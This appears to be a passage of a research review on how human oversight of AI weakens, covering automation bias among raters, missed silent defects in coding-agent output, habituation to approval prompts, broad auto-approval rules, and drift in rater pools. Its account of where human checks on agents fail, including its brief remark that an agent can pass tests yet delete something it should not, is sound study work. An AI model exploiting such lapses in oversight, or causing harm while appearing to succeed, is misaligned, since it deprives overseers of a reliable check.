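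Raters increasingly check labels that a model has proposed instead of writing their own. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the claim was correct. The researchers had prepared the claims by hand. They scored the last seven of ten screens, four of which contained an error.

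Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Only 21% accepted a correct claim that depended on a fine point of those rules. Many mistakes therefore came from not knowing the rules. The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes came from following them.

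Participants who had expressed a favourable view of AI a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a claim. They rejected fewer claims, both wrong and right, with almost no change in accuracy (68% compared with 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra work raised their criterion for rejecting a claim. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

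*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared aided and unaided labelling, using 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions. People who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and the distribution of their labels was closer to the model's. Moving towards the model isn't necessarily a mistake on a subjective question. But where the model is wrong, raters who follow it make systematic errors, which do more harm than random errors to learning from the labels.

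### Silent defects and confident reviewers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people reviewing a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants had to run automatic checks, which the solutions with silent defects passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

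Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones; in the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. The share of defects fixed ranged from 1 in 12 on the hardest task to 9 in 12 on the easiest, while average confidence on each task stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing them with planted errors. Time spent was a better guide. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though they may have spent some of the extra time fixing it.

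In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running the code or asking the agent to check it. But in only 40 did they test a risk related to the task's requirements, and in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised it in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came without a targeted test. Complacency, in the sense of not checking, explains only a handful of the failures, and much more often participants ran checks that could not have found the defect.

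Some programmers may have missed silent defects because they lacked the skill to find them. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had no condition in which people reviewed code they believed a person had written, so it can't separate trust in the agent from the general difficulty of reviewing someone else's code.

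The radiology experiments measured how strong automation bias was under particular conditions, but they can't show whether it grows with use. Beck and colleagues tested for one change over time by making the AI's first three claims either all right or all wrong, which had no effect on how people judged the next seven. Dissanayake and colleagues followed the same people through two rounds, and their detection of silent defects improved from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Between rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions, and one said this had made them suspect a trap.

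The effect of a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One is that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who summarise this irony in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it already applies to people overseeing AI agents. The best-known evidence from experts at work comes from medicine.

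*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

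The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have changed the mix of patients and left doctors busier. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two thirds of the fall, and their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, since it was largest at the centres that started with the highest rates.

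Even if AI caused the fall, doctors may not have lost skill. They did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, so they were still practising without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. That would be a change in effort or habit, which could happen much faster than losing an ability built up over decades. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that doctors shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination. In reply, three of the original researchers called their study hypothesis-generating.

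A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
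|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The rise in detection among inexperienced doctors after AI almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, because three with low detection rates did only a few colonoscopies in that period. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also wasn't randomised, because every doctor went through the periods in the same order. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore still a plausible risk, but the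 evidence conflicts.

### Skills that people never build

Evidence of harm is more consistent for people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI help, but their later unaided ability stays flat or falls. Nobody has measured whether AI is eroding learning at scale, so the paper doesn't claim that it is.

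*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. People asked for help more when it was easier to get, and those who asked performed worse after it was removed than those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so these two groups weren't randomly assigned, and people who were struggling to learn may have asked more often. The first round measured starting ability, but not how quickly each person would have improved alone.

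The work people produce with AI is a poor guide to what they have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that two programmers can produce the same output with AI even if one uses it to support practice and the other to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online programming site and checked which of them reached contests that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with those contests screening out users who rely on AI to avoid practising, while admitting those who use it to support practice. A company needs to test its reviewers without AI to find out whether they can still judge code.

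Rest restores a tired reviewer's capacity to use a skill, but it does not restore a skill that has faded from disuse, because time off is also time without practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. However, the Polish doctors were already working without AI on almost half of their cases, so if the fall in detection was real, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Feedback on what they missed may matter as much as the practice.

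### An overseer who defers to a better system

The definition of automation bias is hardest to apply when the machine is usually better than the person. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an existing example, in which Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, with false-alarm rates of 5.7% and 4.8% respectively. Those rates give a d′ of 1.68 for the system and 1.51 for the reader. It is unclear whether a reader who always agrees with such a system is biased or just sensible.

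In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 items, 100 are faulty. The machine flags 90 of the faulty items and 45 of the 900 sound ones. The overseer has a d′ of 2.12, a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and the faults the machine misses are no harder for a person to see than the ones it catches. The best criterion is still c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, but p is now the chance of a fault given whether the machine flagged the item. For flagged items, p is 67% (90 of 135), so the best criterion is −0.33. For unflagged items, p is 1.2% (10 of 865), and the best criterion is 2.10. For someone working without the machine, it is 1.04.

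| | Errors per 1,000 items | Share of the machine's misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer working alone | 65 | 51% |
| Overseer who always follows the machine | 55 | 0% |
| Overseer who weighs the machine's output with their own evidence | 27 | 15% |

An overseer who always follows the machine can make fewer errors than they would alone. This still counts as automation bias, which is defined by how a person decides, because the overseer has stopped looking for evidence. They also no longer provide any check on the machine. The label doesn't mean that deferring was unreasonable, since that depends on the stakes and on how much time and effort checking takes.

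The overseer who weighs their own judgment together with the machine's isn't biased, yet their catch rate on the machine's misses still falls from 51% to 15%. A fall like the one Taib and colleagues measured therefore doesn't prove automation bias on its own. Whether it shows bias depends on how much a missing flag should have reassured the readers. In that test it should not have reassured them at all, since 14 of the 20 cases the AI left unflagged were cancers. But the researchers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, an unflagged case is very probably healthy, so readers would be justified in requiring somewhat stronger evidence before flagging it themselves.

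Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding form of oversight, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. In the example, synergy depends on the overseer keeping their own skill. If their d′ fell from 2.12 to 0.95, their lowest achievable error rate with the same machine would rise from 27 to 47 per 1,000, and they would catch almost none of the faults the machine missed.

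## Habituation and how to tell it from justified trust

A rested, skilled overseer may stop reading an approval prompt because they have answered it hundreds of times, or because the system has rarely been wrong. In both cases, they approve more and check less. This is a decline in reliability only if they now check less than the system's actual fault rate warrants.

### Habituation, fatigue and trust

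Habituation is the weakening of a response with repetition, excluding any weakening due to tired senses or muscles. *Habituation to pain* takes this standard definition from Rankin and colleagues (2009). Unlike fatigue, habituation grows with the number of exposures rather than the hours worked, and it can outlast a night's sleep. According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, the response recovers at least partly once the stimulus stops, but some of the weakening can last for days or weeks.

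Researchers who study animals have a test that separates habituation from fatigue. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes exposing fruit flies to an odour repeatedly until they stopped jumping at it, then shaking some of them hard for 75 seconds. If the odour had come at intervals of a minute or more, the shaken flies jumped more when it returned than flies that had only rested, which exhausted flies would not have done. At shorter intervals, shaking helped no more than rest, which suggests fatigue. The test works less well on people watching a screen, because a short interruption also revives a bored observer, as Mackworth's telephone call did.

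Trust is a belief about the system, for instance that fewer than 1% of its commands do any harm. It should change when the evidence changes, and it should apply to everything the system does, whatever the approval prompt looks like. Habituation is a response to the prompt and doesn't depend on how good the system is.

One person can show both habituation and trust. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* read an alert properly the first time, and afterwards dismissed it with the thought "I just know that this is not relevant to me". The clinician had stopped testing that belief. The usual terms don't help distinguish the two either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, but most of that would be habituation. The article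 reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic later gave a figure of 97%. Better agents, less attentive users or a different mix of prompts could each explain the difference.

### Security warnings and clinical alerts

The best evidence for habituation to prompts comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over a five-day working week. Their attention to the warnings fell during the week and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones also heeded permission warnings less and less. The drop was much smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing, for example with a red background or a jiggling window. A new background colour gives no information about whether an app is safe, so trust can't easily explain why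 the drop was smaller.

Vance and colleagues also summarise an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text then changed, only 14% noticed at once.

The evidence from clinical alerts is more mixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study of 112 clinicians, they found no such decline for the six newly introduced reminders they could track over time. However, the likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. Ancker and colleagues treat this as overload, which calls for fewer alerts, whereas a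 habituated clinician might respond to a redesigned alert. They also note that overriding an alert is often the right decision.

### 11,429 reviews of code written by agents

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people review these requests differently as they gain experience. They used data from seven months of 2025 from public projects on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and studied the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents. These people did 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each.

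Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. The approval rate rose more, by 14.5 percentage points, between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
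|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments only, no decision | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the reviews that did not approve were comments without a decision, so the 28% approval rate does not show that reviewers were strict. Among reviews that reached a decision, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%. The number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%.

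Among other explanations, Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, which should also have raised approvals of code written by people. In 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects, approvals fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The researchers compared whole pools of reviewers month by month because only 26 individuals had enough agent reviews in both periods for a paired test. The result makes general leniency unlikely, but improving agents would produce the same pattern.

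The median number of changed lines in the agents' pull requests also stayed flat, so the requests did not become easier to approve by getting smaller. However, size is a crude measure of difficulty and does not measure quality.

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, the researchers fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the number of reviews so far and the date. The coefficient for experience was positive for 65% of reviewers, and the coefficient for date was positive for 46%, close to an even split. The result for date counts against the idea that all agents steadily improved. But a reviewer's number of reviews rises with the date, and a typical record of 17 reviews provides little data for separating the two effects. Experience could also lead to better code, if reviewers who give agents their tasks learn which tasks the agents do well.

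The remaining check compared agents. Among people who had reviewed at least two agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7), which suggests that the reviewers changed, not just one product. But in the full sample, Copilot accounts for most of the effect. Its approvals rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3), while the intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all include zero. Every agent that was analysed separately was updated during 2025.

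Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, which is the main gap in their study. They acknowledge that higher approval would be rational if the agents improved. They still favour habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556), and they argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, because justified trust is also a reason to inspect less. Even a reviewer who inspected just as closely would approve more and comment less if the agent improved, since there would be fewer problems to find.

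Review delays don't distinguish habituation from justified trust. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time the pull request spent waiting in a queue. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading.

A follow-up on the same data somewhat weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, expected reviewers who had started to rubber-stamp to write vaguer and more repetitive comments. Reviewers did write fewer comments with experience, but four measures of content, including how often comments named specific code and how often they asked for an action, did not decline, and average length stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones in a statistical representation of meaning, but the changes had no common direction. A classifier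 using those differences to tell late comments from early ones had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always answering "late".

The results may not carry over to people approving commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample was not representative and the developers described their own habits, but people who review code carefully evidently don't always take the same care when approving actions.

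### Auto-approval and interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users give the agent full auto-approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, two trends that seem to conflict. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users reach the higher figure at roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

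Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users who had stopped paying attention would not interrupt more often.

Some of the trust may also have been earned. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that the share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Success in that analysis means, for example, that the tests passed or the user saved the work, and an agent can achieve that and still delete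 something it shouldn't have.

The same data also fit the view that supervision weakened. An interruption comes after the agent has started, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes a second. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), so many interruptions steer the work rather than guard against harm. More than 90% of turns still run without an interruption. Neither rate measures how many harmful actions people stopped under each arrangement, which is what matters for safety.

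The trends may reflect differences between users rather than changes in individual users. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users discovering the setting.

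Standing permissions differ from both habituation and trust because the user no longer has a prompt to ignore. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve shell commands automatically, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Such a rule keeps applying even if the agent or the project changes, whether the user wrote it out of sound judgement or impatience.

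### When checking less is rational

Checking takes time, so an overseer shouldn't check everything. Suppose a reviewer can either read a change or approve it unread. Let p be the chance that it is faulty, q the reviewer's catch rate when they read, L the loss if a fault gets through, and k the cost of reading. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, reading is worthwhile when

p × q × L > k.

Suppose reading a change costs 1 and catches 40% of faults, and each fault that gets through causes a loss of 100. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of changes are faulty. If an agent improves from 5% faulty changes to 1%, the expected loss prevented by reading each change drops from 2 to 0.4, which is less than the cost of reading it, so the reviewer is right to stop.

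Poor prompts can also make skipping rational, by lowering q. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Reading that prompt more carefully would not reveal a fault. The paper analysed 290 reports about agents and files, of which 80 involved auto-approved actions. Users accepted that risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

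The calculation goes wrong when the reviewer has no outside source of feedback. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, so reading is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2, twice its cost. The reviewer catches only 40% of the faults, so they see faults in only 5% × 40% = 2% of changes. If they take 2% as the fault rate, they value reading at 0.02 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.8, which is less than its cost, and they stop reading.

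This reviewer has counted their misses twice, because the 2% already excludes the faults they missed. A reviewer who multiplied the rate at which they caught faults by the loss each fault would have caused would get 2% × 100 = 2, and would keep reading.

Avoiding that mistake doesn't protect a reviewer whose attention slips. If habituation cuts their catch rate from 40% to 15%, they catch faults in 0.75% of changes, and reading this carelessly is worth only 0.75. They have good reason to stop, although reading with their former care would still be worth 2. Their record would look the same if they still caught 40% of faults and the agent's fault rate had fallen to about 1.9%, in which case stopping would be correct. Once they stop reading, they won't notice if the agent gets worse.

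Faults discovered later can correct the estimate. In the original example, the reviewer misses three faulty changes in every 100. If they later hear about just one of the three, the apparent fault rate rises from 2% to 3%. Even with the double counting, reading then seems worth 1.2, and the reviewer keeps reading. Some clinicians in the hospital interviews broke the habit of dismissing alerts after making an error. But a leaked password may do its damage months later, or in a way nobody traces back to the approval.

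The argument also assumes that whoever does the checking bears the loss. A reviewer who would bear only a third of the loss values reading at about 0.67 and skips it, even though reading would benefit the project as a whole. Anthropic's paid testers had even less reason to read, because none of their own code was at risk.

### Observations that would separate the two

Habituation and justified trust predict different responses to the same change in working conditions.

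| Change | If the reviewer is habituated | If the reviewer has justified trust |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks different, but the agent is the same | Checking increases | Checking stays the same |
| An untested agent takes over, and its prompts look the same | Checking stays the same | Checking increases |
| The reviewer returns after two weeks away | Checking partly recovers, then fades again | Checking stays the same |
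| A few changes carry much higher stakes | Reviewers miss the difference and skip these too | Reviewers still read these |

For the comparison to work, reviewers would need to know whether the agent had changed. Otherwise, they might mistake a redesigned prompt for a new version. The experiments with changing security warnings resemble the first row, and their results fit habituation. No one has published a similar experiment on people reviewing coding agents.

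In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is hard to reconcile with justified trust, because knowing about such problems should have made them more careful. But heavy use might explain the result, since people who use agents all day may both see more incidents and approve more actions unread.

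The most direct evidence would be the share of approved code that later turns out to be faulty. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, they approve 800, of which 80 are faulty. If they later approve 870 out of 1,000, the increase could have happened in either of two ways.

| | Faulty requests | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Approved | Faulty among approved |
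|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 60% | 10% | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Later, if the agent improved | 60 | 60% | 10% | 870 | 24 (3%) |
| Later, if reviewers read less | 200 | 39% | 6.5% | 870 | 122 (14%) |

The approval rate rises equally with habituation and justified trust, but the share of faulty code among approved requests rises with habituation and falls with justified trust. Yu, Liu and Zhang call defect rates after approval the cleanest test, but the dataset doesn't include them. Those rates also depend on how thoroughly people look for defects afterwards, and if the agent improved while reviewers read less, the two effects could cancel out. Planting errors would avoid that problem by directly measuring the share that reviewers catch.

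## Drift in rater pools

Habituation and justified trust change how one person judges, but training labels usually come from a pool of raters whose membership keeps changing. The pool's accuracy can therefore fall even when each rater works as well as before. It can also appear to fall because the items or the instructions have changed.

### Three causes of the same fall

Suppose veterans label 90% of items correctly and newcomers 75%. When veterans supply 60% of the labels, the pool's accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%. If many veterans leave and newcomers come to supply 80% of the labels, the pool's accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 75% = 78%, even though no individual rater has become less accurate.

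A fall in measured reliability could come from changes in the rater pool, a decline in individual raters, or a batch of harder items. Giving raters some old items again helps to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Example of a fall from 84% to 78% | Original raters on old items | Current pool on old items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters decline | Veterans drop to 84% and newcomers to 69%, in the same 60/40 mix | Worse | Worse |
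| The mix changes | Newcomers go from 40% to 80% of the labels | Same | Worse |
| The material gets harder | Raters get 90% of easy items and 60% of hard ones right, and hard items go from 20% to 40% of the work | Same | Same |

This test can give wrong results when the instructions change. If a developer starts telling raters to prefer shorter answers, careful raters will contradict some of the old labels, and their accuracy will seem to drop until someone corrects those labels.

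Several causes can also act at once. For individuals and the mix, the change in the pool's accuracy splits exactly into two sums over the groups of raters:

change = Σ (average share × change in accuracy) + Σ (average accuracy × change in share).

A rater pool can become less accurate even when every group in it improves. Suppose veterans improve from 90% to 92% accuracy and newcomers from 75% to 78%, while the mix of veterans to newcomers shifts from 60/40 to 20/80. The pool's accuracy falls from 84% to 80.8%, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. If we weight each change by the average of the before and after values, the improvements in accuracy add 2.6 points and the shift in mix subtracts 5.8.

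### How examiners measure severity

Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades, because a candidate's mark should not depend on who marked the paper or when. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. For each score k and the score just below it,

log[P(k)/P(k−1)] = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty.

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k, and the step difficulty is how hard it is to get from k−1 to k. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* also multiplies the right-hand side by 1.7, which only changes the units. If the right-hand side is 0, the rater is equally likely to give k or k−1. If the rater then becomes more severe by 0.5, the odds of the higher score fall to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61 to 1. A candidate who was weaker by 0.5 would have the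 same odds, so the model can separate severity from ability only if several raters mark the same candidates.

Researchers measure drift by estimating each rater's severity separately for each day or session. A rater may mark only a few dozen essays a day, which makes the daily estimates noisy. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reduced the noise by assuming that severity on day t follows a normal distribution centred on the same rater's severity on day t−1. The standard deviation of that distribution measures how much the rater drifts. In simulations where every rater marked every candidate, the assumption cut the average error in estimated severity from 0.24 to 0.17.

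Uto then asked ten raters to mark the same 134 essays over four days, each in a random order. On a scale where the writers' ability has a standard deviation of about 1, the severity of eight raters changed by 0.2 or less. The rater who drifted most became 0.58 more severe between the second and fourth days, which divided the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.7. The average severity of the ten hardly changed. Uto instructed three more raters to drift, and the model recovered each pattern.

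The raters differed from each other much more than they drifted. On the first day, the most severe and most lenient raters were 1.38 apart, so replacing one rater with another could change the marks more than any change in a single rater's severity that week. Experience explains some of these differences. In *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, teachers with four to six years of experience in rating high-stakes tests had an average severity of 0.03, and those with none had −0.20. If the share of experienced raters in a pool of these two groups fell from 60% to 20%, average severity would drop by about 0.09 even if no individual rater's severity changed.

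A rater's severity resembles the criterion in signal detection theory more than it resembles sensitivity. It affects scores and decisions about whether an answer is acceptable. When raters compare two answers, severity that applies equally to both cancels out, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward. Pairwise comparison therefore protects training data from drift in severity, but not from a decline in a rater's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

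### The same performance, early and late

In an exam, marks might fall during the day because examiners become stricter or because later candidates are weaker. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, separated these two causes in a clinical exam for 113 medical students. Some examiners scored videos of earlier performances between live students. Each video came early in the session for some examiners and late for others. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos scored an average of 19.9 when they came early and 18.6 when they came late. The performances were identical, so the examiners' scoring must have changed. The difference is about a third of the standard deviation of students' scores, enough to matter to a student near the pass mark.

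Scores from the whole exam, most of them for live students, showed no such trend. Students who reached an examiner late had already practised at other stations, and their improvement may have offset the stricter marking. Among earlier studies of similar exams, Yeates and colleagues cite one in which scores rose by 0.88% with each station and another in which they fell by 0.14%, but neither study could rule out a change in the students.

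Rater drift in well-run testing programmes can be tiny, even over several years. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises the scoring company's own analysis of a school test in several American states from 2016 to 2018. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, while on essays they became more severe on some traits and more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's score by less than one point, on scales that were between 432 and 582 points wide. These raters regularly scored answers that experts had already scored, and raters in a labelling project without such checks might drift further.

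Drift can also make raters more accurate. *Changes in the severity of marking* reports that, over five checks of people marking an English school writing test, experienced markers became more lenient by a quarter of a mark and new markers by half a mark. Both groups had started out too severe, so they ended closer to the correct marks.

### Raters' agreement with their own earlier labels

Having a rater label the same item twice provides a check that needs no answer key. If a rater labels two-option items with accuracy a, and errors on the two occasions are independent, the two labels match with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 82% for a rater with 90% accuracy and 62.5% for one with 75%. If accuracy falls from a₁ to a₂ between the occasions, the probability is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), or 74% for a drop from 90% to 80%.

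A rater with a steady accuracy of 85% would also repeat about 74% of their judgments, so a single self-agreement rate can't reveal decline. A developer would have to compare the rate for items repeated after a few days with the rate for items repeated after several months. Even this comparison wouldn't detect consistent mistakes, because a rater who makes the same mistake every time agrees perfectly with themselves.

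In the clinical exam, some examiners scored students live and later scored videos of the same performances. The two sets of scores did not differ systematically, which suggests that the examiners' average severity was stable. However, large increases and decreases in individual students' scores can cancel out in the average.

Other long-term studies compare raters with an expert standard. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, 315 practitioners rated clients' problems on a standard scale. Their total scores had an average correlation with the correct ones of 0.990 after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. The decline was very small, but only 193 people contributed to the last figure, and those who stayed may have been the more careful ones. Correlation also does not measure severity, so a rater who scores every case 10 points too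 low still has a correlation of 1.

### Six months on a crowdsourcing platform

The largest public record of raters over time in AI labelling comes from the Chinese company NetEase. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) released about 6 million labels from 2,413 workers in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, most of them collected over roughly six months. The tasks were three-option questions, such as which of three gestures differed most from the others. The platform issued the questions in sets, which workers usually finished within a short time, such as a day.

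Wang and colleagues subtracted each worker's accuracy on each set from their overall accuracy. Some of the differences exceeded 0.5. For a worker who is right 90% of the time overall, a gap that large means scoring below 40% on a set, close to or below the 33% expected from pure guessing.

Gaps this large don't show that workers declined, because the sets differed in type of task as well as date, and a worker who answered only a handful of questions in a set could do badly by chance. A comparison of methods for combining the workers' answers gives a better clue. The most accurate method got 95.3% of tasks right when it estimated one accuracy for each worker over the whole period, 95.4% when it made a separate estimate for each type of task, and 96.7% when it made a separate estimate for each set. Something besides the type of task must have varied between sets, possibly the workers' performance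 over time or the difficulty of the questions.

New workers also kept arriving throughout the period, so the mix was changing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Long-Term Annotators* that platforms increasingly want annotators who stay, because labelling now involves harder judgements, such as whether a sentence is ethical. Their method for combining labels gives each annotator a single accuracy based on all past work. If someone was right 95% of the time in the first half of that record and 80% in the second, the method would give them an accuracy of 87.5%.

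### Raters who ask a language model

Ratings can also change because raters hand the work to an AI system. Most estimates of how often this happens come from surveys and writing tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two online marketplaces for small paid jobs. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise texts, a task that suits such models unusually well.

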